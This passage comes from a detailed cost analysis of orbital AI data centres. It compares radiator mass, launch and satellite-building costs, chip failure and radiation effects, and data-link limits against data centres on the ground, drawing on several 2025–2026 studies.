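Running the radiator at 127°C instead of 77°C would cut the required area by about 40%, before counting the heat it absorbs. But the chips would be hotter than the radiator, because the temperature drops at each step from the chip's packaging through a cooling plate and the coolant. High-performance chips work less efficiently and wear out sooner when they run hot. Pumping the coolant faster reduces the temperature difference but uses more power, which requires more solar panels and produces more heat.

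Large radiators are also more likely to be hit by debris. Engineers can divide them into sections with valves, so that one hole doesn't drain the whole system, but the valves and extra pipes add mass.

Parrack and Moorhouse estimate that new radiators could shed 170 to 360 watts per kilogram, compared with about 13 on the International Space Station. At the station's rate, the radiators alone would weigh 96 kg per kilowatt of computing. The improvement would come from carbon-fiber panels that weigh 2.4 kg per square meter instead of 14 to 17, coatings that absorb little sunlight, and running the radiators at 40°C instead of −40°C. Engineers have demonstrated each of these separately but have never combined them at this scale. Turyshev's more cautious figure is 100 watts per kilogram.

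A reader found that Parrack and Moorhouse had underestimated the infrared heat a radiator absorbs from Earth. They accepted the correction, which reduces the cooling by about 8% in one of their cases and doesn't change their conclusion.

Estimates of the radiator area needed still differ by a factor of four. *Space-Based Data Centers*, a 2026 Boston Consulting Group analysis by Elbert, Werlé and colleagues, gives roughly 400 square meters for a 100 kW satellite. Turyshev's assumptions give 250, and van Berkel's give about 95, counting both faces of the panel. Van Berkel's figure is a lower limit because he assumes a radiator that runs at 97°C, absorbs no heat and emits perfectly.

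If 400 square meters is right, the radiators would weigh 20 kg per kilowatt at Turyshev's 5 kg per square meter, 7.5 kg more than he assumes. Launching the extra mass on a Falcon 9 would cost about $25,000 per kilowatt. That could double the cost of infrastructure compared with a typical site on the ground, but is far too little to make it 100 times higher.

### What 40 kilograms per kilowatt allows

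If an orbital data center weighs 40 kg per kilowatt, launch and construction together can cost at most $250 per kilogram to match ground infrastructure that costs $10,000 per kilowatt. The limit rises to $1,000 per kilogram if the ground infrastructure costs $40,000 per kilowatt. Every $1,000 per kilowatt spent on links and operations lowers either limit by $25 per kilogram.

Current launch prices are well above these limits. Falcon 9's public price comes to about $3,400 per kilogram, so launching 40 kg costs $136,000. Launch alone therefore costs 3.4 to 13.6 times as much as infrastructure on Earth.

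Parrack and Moorhouse, like the Boston Consulting Group analysts, use a lower current price of about $1,500 per kilogram. This is close to the $1,800 that Google's researchers found for Falcon Heavy, a larger rocket that reaches that price only if the customer fills it. At $1,500, launch costs $60,000 per kilowatt, or 1.5 to 6 times the cost of the infrastructure on the ground. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026) puts current prices at several thousand euros per kilogram, which is closer to the Falcon 9 figure.

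For infrastructure to cost 100 times as much in orbit, building and launching the spacecraft would together have to cost $25,000 to $100,000 per kilogram. Launch accounts for $3,400 of that, so the spacecraft would have to cost at least $21,600 per kilogram to build, over six times as much as launching it.

### What satellites cost to build

Some satellites cost tens of thousands of dollars per kilogram. In 2010, Iridium ordered 81 satellites from Thales Alenia Space for $2.1 billion, or about $26 million each. Each weighs 860 kg, so they cost about $30,000 per kilogram, including development. One-off scientific spacecraft can cost far more. The James Webb Space Telescope weighs about 6 tons and cost about $10 billion, or more than $1.5 million per kilogram.

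Mass-produced satellites are much cheaper. OneWeb's cost about $1 million each, or $6,700 per kilogram. SpaceX executives said that early Starlink satellites cost well under $1 million, or less than $3,800 per kilogram. At 40 kg per kilowatt, only the Iridium price would put the combined cost of launch and construction in the range needed for a multiple of 100.

But Iridium's and OneWeb's satellites also weigh far more than 40 kg per kilowatt. The table combines their construction costs with the masses and power outputs that Google's researchers collected, and adds launch at $3,400 per kilogram. The resulting figures are a reconstruction based on the solar panels' power output, so the cost per kilowatt delivered to chips would be higher.

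| Satellite | Build cost per kg | Mass per kW of solar power (kg) | Build and launch per kW | Multiple of infrastructure cost on Earth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink v1 | Under $3,800 | 37 | Under $270,000 | Under 7 to 27 |
| OneWeb | $6,700 | 188 | $1.9 million | 47 to 190 |
| Iridium | $30,000 | 430 | $14 million | 360 to 1,440 |

Only the range for OneWeb's satellite, an ordinary mass-produced one launched at today's price, includes 100. Corio's figure is therefore realistic for infrastructure if someone puts chips on a satellite that wasn't designed to supply much power. It is too high for a satellite like Starlink's, even at today's launch prices.

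An operator planning a large data center would choose a lighter design, but the heavier satellites may be closer to what Google has now. If Google's 1 kW test satellite weighs 200 kg, it has slightly more mass per kilowatt than OneWeb's satellites.

The Chinese version of Corio's remark is about launch alone, and would be true only of an even heavier satellite. At $3,400 per kilogram, launching OneWeb's satellite costs 16 to 64 times as much as infrastructure on Earth for the same power, and launching Iridium's costs 37 to 146 times as much.

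### Launch compared with the energy bill

Corio may also have meant a comparison with energy costs, which is possible using figures from Agüera y Arcas and colleagues. They calculated the yearly launch cost per kilowatt at launch prices of $3,600 per kilogram and $200 per kilogram, their target. At $3,600, the yearly cost per kilowatt is $14,700 for a recent Starlink satellite and $135,800 for a OneWeb satellite.

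Scaled to $3,400 for consistency, the Starlink launch cost is about 5 to 24 times the $570 to $3,000 that an American data center spends on power each year. For OneWeb's satellite, the range is 43 to 224. These ratios are also a reconstruction, since the Google researchers didn't publish them and Corio hasn't said she used them. But an employee could easily get "up to 100 times" from numbers in Google's own research, provided the satellite was heavy for its power.

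If she meant that, a whole data center in space would cost only about 7 to 24 times as much as one on Earth, which is a much weaker claim than most readers took from her remark.

### What Starship has shown so far

Starship is the main reason to expect launch prices to fall far below those of Falcon 9. By the end of 2025, SpaceX had flown it 11 times, caught three of its boosters (the lower stages), and flown two of those again. It had not yet reused an upper stage, which has to survive reentry at a much higher speed than the booster.

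SpaceX lost Starship's upper stage on each of the rocket's first three flights of 2025. The tenth test flight, on August 26, 2025, went much better, according to the European Space Policy Institute's *Data Centres in Space* (2025). The upper stage released its first payloads, a set of dummy satellites, and restarted an engine in space. It was damaged during reentry but landed upright in the Indian Ocean. No Starship flight through 2025 carried a working satellite to orbit.

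In May 2026, Parrack and Moorhouse reported that SpaceX aimed to finish developing Starship late that year and still had several milestones to reach. In August, Elbert and colleagues rated launch technology at 8 on NASA's nine-point readiness scale and expected it to reach 9 within two years. A rocket can reach 9 and still be expensive, because the price depends on how often SpaceX can reuse it and how much work it needs between flights.

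The Starship prices in these studies are all assumptions. ESPI assumes $10 million per launch with five flights per vehicle, or $114 per kilogram. That falls between the Google researchers' estimates of SpaceX's cost with no reuse and with ten flights per vehicle, so it is closer to SpaceX's cost than to what a customer would pay. At the 75% margin from the Google paper, customers would pay about $460 per kilogram.

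Launches also cost more per kilogram to the sun-synchronous orbits that data centers would use. ESPI assumes that Starship can carry 125 tons to low Earth orbit but only 70% of that, 87.5 tons, to sun-synchronous orbits. A launch that costs $200 per kilogram to low Earth orbit would then cost about $285 per kilogram to a dawn-dusk sun-synchronous orbit. Forecasts that use the low Earth orbit price without this adjustment understate the cost of orbital computing.

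### Why other estimates are so much lower

Van Berkel estimates that launching a gigawatt would cost $2 billion, or $2,000 per kilowatt. With Turyshev's mass and the Falcon 9 price, it would cost $136 billion. Van Berkel assumes a launch price of $200 per kilogram, 1/17 of the Falcon 9 price, and a mass of 10 kg per kilowatt, a quarter of Turyshev's. These two assumptions account for the whole difference.

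The mass comes from Musk's statement that a ton of satellite could supply 100 kW. Van Berkel's own table of Starlink satellites lists twice as much mass, 20 kg per kilowatt, even for the next generation, which would raise the launch cost to $4 billion. That is still small compared with the $35 billion to $60 billion he gives for a gigawatt data center on Earth, but it excludes the cost of building the satellites.

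Parrack and Moorhouse find that solar power in orbit would cost the same as off-grid power on the ground if launch cost about $250 per kilogram. At about $50, it would cost $25 to $45 per megawatt-hour, less than any current source on Earth. Turyshev's strictest limit is also $250 per kilogram, but that has to cover construction as well as launch. For a whole data center, Parrack and Moorhouse's threshold is lower, at around $100 per kilogram, and assumes modest reductions in the mass of servers and cooling equipment.

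They expect orbital data centers to become competitive within three to five years if Starship stays on schedule. That would be 2029 to 2031, before Google's researchers expect even the $200 launch price.

ESPI's cost model, from the Technical University of Munich, shows how much the design matters. It compares a gigawatt data center on Earth with two versions in orbit, both at $114 per kilogram. One uses 96 large units of about 10 MW each, and the other uses 6,700 satellites of 150 kW each.

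In the model, infrastructure on Earth costs $10.55 million per megawatt. In space, the large units cost $12.1 million per megawatt, including launch and insurance, and the small satellites cost $36.6 million, or about 1.15 and 3.5 times as much as on Earth. Adding computing hardware, at $19.2 million per megawatt in every case, lowers these multiples to 1.05 and 1.9.

Most of the small satellites' extra cost comes from communications equipment, at $13.3 million per megawatt compared with $0.3 million for the large units, and from launch, at $12.2 million compared with $3 million. The satellites also cost more to keep running, because the model assumes chips last only two years in orbit, and the operator has to replace the whole satellite when they fail. Over five years, the small satellites cost 2.7 times as much as a data center on Earth, and the large units about 1.3 times as much.

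Robots would have to assemble and maintain the large units, and ESPI reports that nobody sells robots that can build such structures. SpaceX and Google plan to use smaller satellites, so the more expensive version is the better guide to their costs.

ESPI's results also depend heavily on Starship. Replacing $114 per kilogram with Falcon 9's $3,400, and changing nothing else, raises the infrastructure multiple to about 9 for the large units and 37 for the small satellites. With computing hardware included, the multiples are about 4 and 14. The real figures could be higher, since satellites designed for Starship's much larger cargo bay wouldn't fit in Falcon 9.

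Elbert and colleagues estimate that data centers in space would today cost 2.5 to 3 times as much as those on Earth, including chips, electricity and replacements over 20 years. They put the total at $660 million to $750 million per megawatt in orbit and $230 million to $300 million on the ground. They assume that launch costs $1,500 per kilogram and $30 billion per gigawatt, which implies a mass of only 20 kg per kilowatt.

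Elbert and colleagues assume in their estimate for "today" that companies have already solved the engineering problems and can mass-produce the satellites. No company can do this yet, so a buyer who ordered an orbital data center now would also have to pay for that work.

Launch makes up only about a fifth of Elbert and colleagues' total for orbit, so even with free launch, a data center there would cost about twice as much as one on Earth. Chips make up about half of the total, or at least $330 million per megawatt, which is more than the whole data center costs on Earth. Elbert and colleagues must therefore assume that an operator in orbit buys more chips, or more expensive ones, whereas some studies treat the cost of chips as equal in both places.

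They expect data centers in space to cost 1.5 to 1.8 times as much as those on Earth in five to ten years, if launch prices fall by 67% and satellites weigh half as much. In their most optimistic case, the multiple falls to 1.1. SemiAnalysis forecasts a multiple of 1.3 for the early 2030s.

*Terrestrial Data Centers Are Getting Expensive Enough to Make Space Cheap* (2026), by a research director at the technology analysis firm Futurum, gives a higher figure for infrastructure alone. It reports about $75,000 per kilowatt in orbit and $17,000 on the ground, a roughly 4.5-fold difference that is mostly due to launch. Adding $30,000 of chips to both lowers the multiple to 2.2. The analyst expects the total cost of new data centers on Earth to approach $100,000 per kilowatt as Nvidia's systems get more expensive. If the increase is all in the chips, and they cost the same in orbit, the multiple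 falls to about 1.6 without any improvement in rockets or satellites, but orbit would still cost $58,000 more per kilowatt.

| Estimate | Launch price per kg | Mass per kW (kg) | Costs compared | Cost multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van Berkel | $200 | 10 | Launch alone against full cost on Earth | 0.03 to 0.06 |
| Parrack and Moorhouse | About $100 | Lighter than current designs | Full cost | About 1 |
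| ESPI, large units | $114 | 26 | Infrastructure | 1.15 |
| ESPI, small satellites | $114 | 107 | Infrastructure | 3.5 |
| Elbert and colleagues, in 5 to 10 years | $500 | 10 | Full cost over 20 years | 1.5 to 1.8 |
| Elbert and colleagues, today | $1,500 | 20 | Full cost over 20 years | 2.5 to 3 |
| The Futurum Group | Not given | Not given | Infrastructure | About 4.5 |
| Turyshev, at Falcon 9's price | $3,400 | 40 | Launch alone against infrastructure on Earth | 3.4 to 13.6 |
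| OneWeb satellite (reconstruction) | $3,400 | 188 | Infrastructure | 47 to 190 |

The masses in the table for ESPI are its launch costs divided by its launch price. They may overstate the satellites' weight, since bulky satellites can fill a rocket before reaching its weight limit.

The lowest multiples require very cheap spacecraft as well as cheaper rockets. *The $200/kg Threshold*, a commentator's analysis, assumes that a spacecraft of about 41 kg per kilowatt can be built for $8 million per megawatt, or roughly $190 per kilogram. With launch at $200 per kilogram, the infrastructure costs 1.2 to 1.6 times as much as on Earth. ESPI's figures imply a similar construction cost of around $200 per kilogram.

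OneWeb's satellites cost more than 30 times that, and early Starlink satellites may have cost up to 19 times that, although SpaceX has since gained a lot of experience building them. Much of a computing satellite would be solar panel and radiator, which should be cheaper per kilogram than radios and antennas. Mass production can also make complex machines very cheap, as with a family car, which costs about $20 per kilogram. But at a build cost of $3,000 per kilogram for a computing satellite, infrastructure in orbit would still cost 3 to 12 times as much as on Earth even if launch were free.

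## Repair, lifetime and data links

A satellite that breaks, ages or waits for data costs its owner as much as one that works all day, so the cost per kilowatt launched understates the cost of the computing an orbital data center delivers. Turyshev's limits on launch and construction costs, for example, don't yet count lost hardware or idle time. Chinese newspaper reports of Corio's talk also said that maintenance is difficult, though the newspapers may have added that point themselves.

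### What failed chips cost

AI chips fail often. Parrack and Moorhouse cite a Meta cluster of 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips that had 419 hardware failures in 54 days, or about one every three hours. On the ground, a technician replaces the broken part and the work resumes from the last saved copy. Parrack and Moorhouse expect no such repairs in orbit for the foreseeable future, so a failed chip would stay out of service and the panels and radiators that served it would be wasted.

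They use Meta's data to estimate that about 9% of chips are lost each year. Counting all 419 failures in that data would give about 17% a year, so the 9% must include only around half of them, presumably those that ruined a chip or its memory. If 91% of chips survive each year, the satellite loses 38% of its computing in five years.

Parrack and Moorhouse therefore add 38% to the cost of launch and everything else except the chips. They leave out the chips because an operator on Earth has to buy the same replacements. But they explain in a footnote that a technician on Earth can put those replacements into existing racks, while an operator in orbit has to launch more satellites.

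The 38% is a reasonable shortcut. An operator who needed full capacity at the end of the fifth year would have to launch 60% more chips at the start. One who cared only about total computing over the five years would need about 25% more, because on average 80% of the chips would be working.

Parrack and Moorhouse call the failure rate of chips in space one of the larger unknowns, and one reader told them it was generous to assume that chips fail no faster there than on Earth. Chips in orbit avoid dust and humidity, but they have to survive a launch and then radiation.

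The penalty is modest when launch is cheap. In their middle scenario, with launch at $100 per kilogram, a gigawatt in orbit costs $35 billion over five years, compared with $37.6 billion for a grid-connected data center on Earth. Computing hardware accounts for $25.6 billion of each total. Of the remaining $9.4 billion for the orbital data center, about $2.6 billion pays for the extra 38%. At $250 per kilogram, the orbital total rises to $48.2 billion and the penalty to about $6 billion.

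### Whether chips become outdated first

Supporters of orbital computing can reply that failed chips matter little if the whole satellite is outdated after five years. Parrack and Moorhouse expect new chips to deliver 5 to 10 times as much computing per watt every few years. They therefore plan to replace the hardware about every five years and see no point in paying much more for solar cells that last 15 or 20 years.

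A short life brings a small saving. The cheap silicon solar cells that Parrack and Moorhouse favor lose about 8% of their output a year, which leaves 66% after five years. By then only 62% of the chips would still be working, so the aging panels could power all of them. An operator could therefore leave out most, perhaps all, of the 52% extra panel capacity that Parrack and Moorhouse included to offset aging.

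But rapid obsolescence also favors data centers on Earth, where an operator can put new chips into an old building. In orbit, without repair, each new generation of chips needs a new spacecraft. Parrack and Moorhouse spread the cost of infrastructure over 20 years on Earth and five in orbit. If capital costs 10% a year, a dollar of infrastructure costs 12 cents a year over 20 years and 26 cents a year over five. A dollar spent on a spacecraft therefore costs more than twice as much per year as a dollar spent on a building, even if no chip ever fails.

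Five years may also be the wrong lifetime to assume. According to Breakthrough Journal's *Data Centers Won't Be In Space Anytime Soon*, the strain of training wears chips out in two to three years, which would make a five-year satellite partly useless for much of its life. The reader who questioned the failure rate pointed out that longer-lasting chips also favor Earth, because a chip still useful after five years can keep running in a building but not on a satellite at the end of its life. If rents are rising even for chips six to eight years old, as Zlatev argued against Chanos, some chips do remain useful for that long.

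### Repair by robot

In *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, Turyshev (2026) worked out what repair in orbit would take, using the example of a 1 MW group of ten 100 kW satellites with an eleventh in reserve. Their chips sit in 200 removable 5 kW cartridges, which robots can exchange while the frame and power supply stay in orbit for 10 to 15 years.

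Turyshev assumes that 12% of the cartridges fail each year, or 24 of the 200. Pumps, storage drives and other parts bring the total to about 70 unplanned repairs a year. Planned replacements of aging or outdated parts add 323 to 349 jobs, almost five times the number of unplanned repairs. That supports the view that random failure isn't the main problem, although the failure rates are design assumptions rather than measurements from orbit.

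The replacement parts would weigh 5.3 to 9 tons a year for each megawatt, with a middle estimate of 6.6 tons. Launching 6.6 tons at $200 per kilogram costs about $1,300 a year per kilowatt, more than twice what a data center with cheap power pays for electricity. At Falcon 9's price, it costs about $22,000. Neither figure includes the cost of the parts. Robots, stored parts and the reserve satellite also raise the mass in Turyshev's middle case from 49 to 61 kg per kilowatt.

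Repair would still be much better than throwing satellites away. Replacing whole satellites every four years would require launching 12.5 tons per megawatt each year, compared with 1.25 tons for replacing only the cartridges. Boston Consulting Group (BCG) estimates that robotic servicing could extend a satellite's usual life of five to seven years by two to three times.

The robots would have to be extremely reliable. At 400 jobs a year per megawatt, a 99% success rate would leave 4,000 jobs unfinished each year in a gigawatt system. A system that size would need more than 200 robots just for routine work. Turyshev wants fewer than one job in 1,000 to need outside help. Mistakes could also do damage quickly, since a cartridge that loses its cooling heats up by about 0.4°C a second and uses up a 25°C safety margin in about a minute.

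For now, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google suggest a simpler approach, launching spare chips. This needs no robots but brings back the extra spacecraft and launch costs that Parrack and Moorhouse calculated.

### What radiation does to the chips

Radiation damages chips gradually, and a single particle can flip a bit and change a number during a calculation. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tested Google's Trillium TPU for both effects at a University of California, Davis, laboratory. They fired a beam of protons at the chip while it ran memory tests and an AI model.

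The researchers expect a chip in Google's planned orbit, behind 10 mm of aluminum, to absorb about 0.15 krad of radiation a year, or 0.75 krad in five years. One krad is 1,000 rad, a unit of absorbed radiation. The TPU's memory began to show irregularities after 2 krad, nearly three times the expected five-year dose. Other tests ran correctly up to 15 krad, the highest dose the researchers tried. They tested only one chip at that level, but the margin suggests that gradual radiation damage won't limit the life of a well-shielded satellite.

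The margin disappears with thinner shielding. Turyshev estimates that hardware in a 600 km dawn-dusk orbit would receive about 5 krad over five years behind a few millimeters of aluminum, well above the dose at which the memory problems began. Altitude matters as much as shielding. Parrack and Moorhouse estimate a dose of 1 to 2 krad a year at 800 km, even behind 10 mm of shielding, so memory could become unreliable within two years. This makes the shadow-free orbits above 1,400 km poorly suited to ordinary AI chips.

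Shielding is fairly cheap. Parrack and Moorhouse calculate that launching a 20 mm shell to protect $9 million worth of chips would cost about $200,000 at $500 per kilogram.

Bit flips are harder to deal with. The TPU produced a silent error, a wrong result with no warning, about once per 17 rad. At that rate, a chip in orbit would make about nine silent errors a year. If it handled one request a second, roughly one request in 3 million would go wrong, which the Google team thinks is probably acceptable for answering users' queries.

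The Google team wants more research before drawing a conclusion about training. During training, thousands of chips repeatedly combine their results, so an error on one can spread to the rest. At the measured rate, 100,000 chips would make about 100 silent errors an hour. Parrack and Moorhouse expect that later training will correct most of these errors or that error-correcting codes will catch them. The codes work well for ordinary memory, but the Google team found that most silent errors start in the chip's processing circuits and on-chip memory, without triggering the main memory's error warnings.

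Detected errors could be expensive too. The TPU's main memory had an uncorrectable error about once per 44 rad, and each one stopped the test. That is more than three a year per chip, far above the 0.01 to 0.1 that Parrack and Moorhouse estimate for a chip like the H100. At the TPU's rate, a cluster the size of Meta's would have one about every nine minutes. If each error halts the whole training run, the operator loses all the work since the last saved copy. Saving more often would reduce that loss, but it also takes time.

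Breakthrough Journal argues that an orbital data center would need three identical systems running in parallel, which would at least triple its cost. Google's results don't support that need for ordinary queries, where one silent error in 3 million requests is probably tolerable. Some users might pay for the extra systems where a wrong answer is dangerous.

### Links between satellites

Training the largest models also requires very fast connections. Van Berkel compares a 1 GW data center on the ground, with 8,000 racks of chips, to 8,000 satellites that each carry about one rack of chips. On the ground, layers of switches let any rack exchange data directly with any other. In orbit, each satellite has laser links to only four neighbors if the satellites form a flat grid, or six if they form a cube, and data for a distant satellite has to pass through many others.

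Van Berkel compares the networks by their bisection bandwidth, the amount of data that can pass each second between two equal halves of the machine. On the ground, 4,000 racks can each send data over 72 links at 100 gigabytes per second each, a total of 28,800 terabytes per second. In the cube, about 800 laser links connect the two halves. At 12.5 gigabytes per second each, the speed of Starlink's lasers, they carry 10 terabytes per second. The total for the flat grid is 2.25 terabytes per second.

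This matters because of how companies train large models. Each rack holds a copy of the model and processes different text, and then all the racks average the changes they have calculated. For a model with a trillion parameters, van Berkel estimates that the machine performs about 500,000 calculations for every byte that crosses between the halves:

maximum training speed = bisection bandwidth × 500,000 calculations per byte

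The cube would reach 5 × 10¹⁸ calculations a second. The data center on the ground would reach about 2 × 10²¹, limited by its chips rather than its network. The cube would train an AI model about 400 times more slowly than the data center on the ground, and the flat grid about 1,800 times more slowly. Van Berkel calls the model behind these figures crude and says only that training in orbit would cost over 100 times as much.

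Google's planned laser links could remove most of this gap. At 10,000 gigabits per second, 100 times Starlink's speed, the cube would be 4 times slower than a cluster on the ground and the flat grid 18 times slower, by the same calculation. With sixteen such beams between each pair of neighbors, bandwidth would hardly be a limit. But the Google team's laboratory test reached less than a tenth of the planned speed, and its example cluster is about a hundredth the size of the one in this calculation.

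Even with faster links, data would take 600 to 1,800 microseconds to cross the orbital network, compared with about 4 on the ground. The operator would also have to keep 32,000 to 48,000 laser beams on target and send data around any satellite that failed. Van Berkel finds it "not credible" that training the most advanced models in space could be cost-effective within two to three years, and considers even ten years optimistic.

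Running a finished model, known as inference, is much easier. Each request is independent, and a handful of racks can serve many users of a trillion-parameter model. Van Berkel expects that a single satellite will soon be able to handle this work, at which point the links between satellites will hardly matter. Starcloud's Philip Johnston considers inference the first and biggest opportunity, according to Sequoia Capital's *Greetings, Earthlings*.

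### Links to the ground

Requests and results still have to travel between the satellite and Earth. Turyshev calculates how much data a satellite can exchange with the ground for each kilowatt-hour of computing. In the example, a laser sends 200 gigabits per second, about the best anyone has demonstrated from low orbit, but a ground station is in view only 20% of the time. With four stations that each have clear skies half the time, at least one is clear 94% of the time. Interruptions and other overheads use up 30% of what remains, leaving an average of about 26 gigabits per second.

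For a 1 MW satellite whose chips are busy 80% of the time, that allows an exchange of 14.8 gigabytes per kilowatt-hour. With the same laser, a 100 kW satellite could exchange 148 gigabytes per kilowatt-hour, and a 10 MW satellite only 1.48.

Text queries fit within these limits. Suppose each answer takes 0.3 watt-hours of computing and 10 kilobytes of data. A kilowatt-hour then produces about 33 megabytes, less than 1/400 of what the 1 MW satellite could send per kilowatt-hour. Training also fits if the operator loads the data in advance. So does analyzing other satellites' images, which reduces the data sent to Earth. Services that constantly read and write files stored on Earth don't fit.

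In the example, Turyshev assumes that satellites never have to share a ground station. If ten share one, each gets a tenth of its capacity. An operator could instead buy capacity on another company's satellite network, but a workload near the 1 MW limit would use about 105,000 gigabytes a year per kilowatt. Even at one cent per gigabyte, that would cost about $1,000 a year for each kilowatt, as much as many data centers on Earth pay for power.

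### From cost at launch to cost per unit delivered

In the earlier illustration, a data center on Earth costs 3, with 1 for infrastructure and 2 for chips. If an orbital data center costs 3 times as much when it starts operating, its total would be 9, with 7 for the spacecraft and launch and 2 for the chips.

Adding 38% to the spacecraft and launch, as Parrack and Moorhouse do for dead chips, raises the 7 to 9.7 and the multiple to 3.9. Some satellites will also fail completely. If a fraction *λ* of them fails each year over a planned life of *T* years, Turyshev multiplies the cost by

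*λT* / (1 − *e*^(−*λT*))

Over five years, this factor is 1.08 if 3% fail each year and 1.27 if 10% do. Turyshev would accept a rate of at most 3% for a long-lived system. Chips also sit idle some of the time. Parrack and Moorhouse assume the solar panels produce 95% of their full output, while Turyshev assumes in a data-link example that the chips are busy 80% of the time.

| Step | Milder case | Harsher case |
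|---|---|---|
| Cost multiple at launch | 3 | 3 |
| After allowing for dead chips | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| After losing 3% or 10% of satellites a year | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| With chips working 95% or 80% of the time | 4.4 | 6.2 |

The harsher case is probably too harsh, because it assumes that chips on Earth are never idle, and the 10% loss may include some failures already counted among the dead chips. But both cases leave out the longer life of buildings on Earth. Including it would raise the final multiples to about 5.4 and 7.6 if capital costs 10% a year.

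A contract like Google's with SpaceX could cover costs 5 to 6.7 times those on Earth, before interest and running costs. An orbital data center at 3 times the cost on Earth would therefore look comfortably profitable, but it could lose money once its owner works out the cost per unit of computing delivered.

Van Berkel's factor of 100 for training the largest models over today's laser links exceeds all these losses. Even if the satellites cost no more than a data center on Earth, training on them would cost over 100 times as much. But in the reported remarks, Corio didn't distinguish training from other uses.
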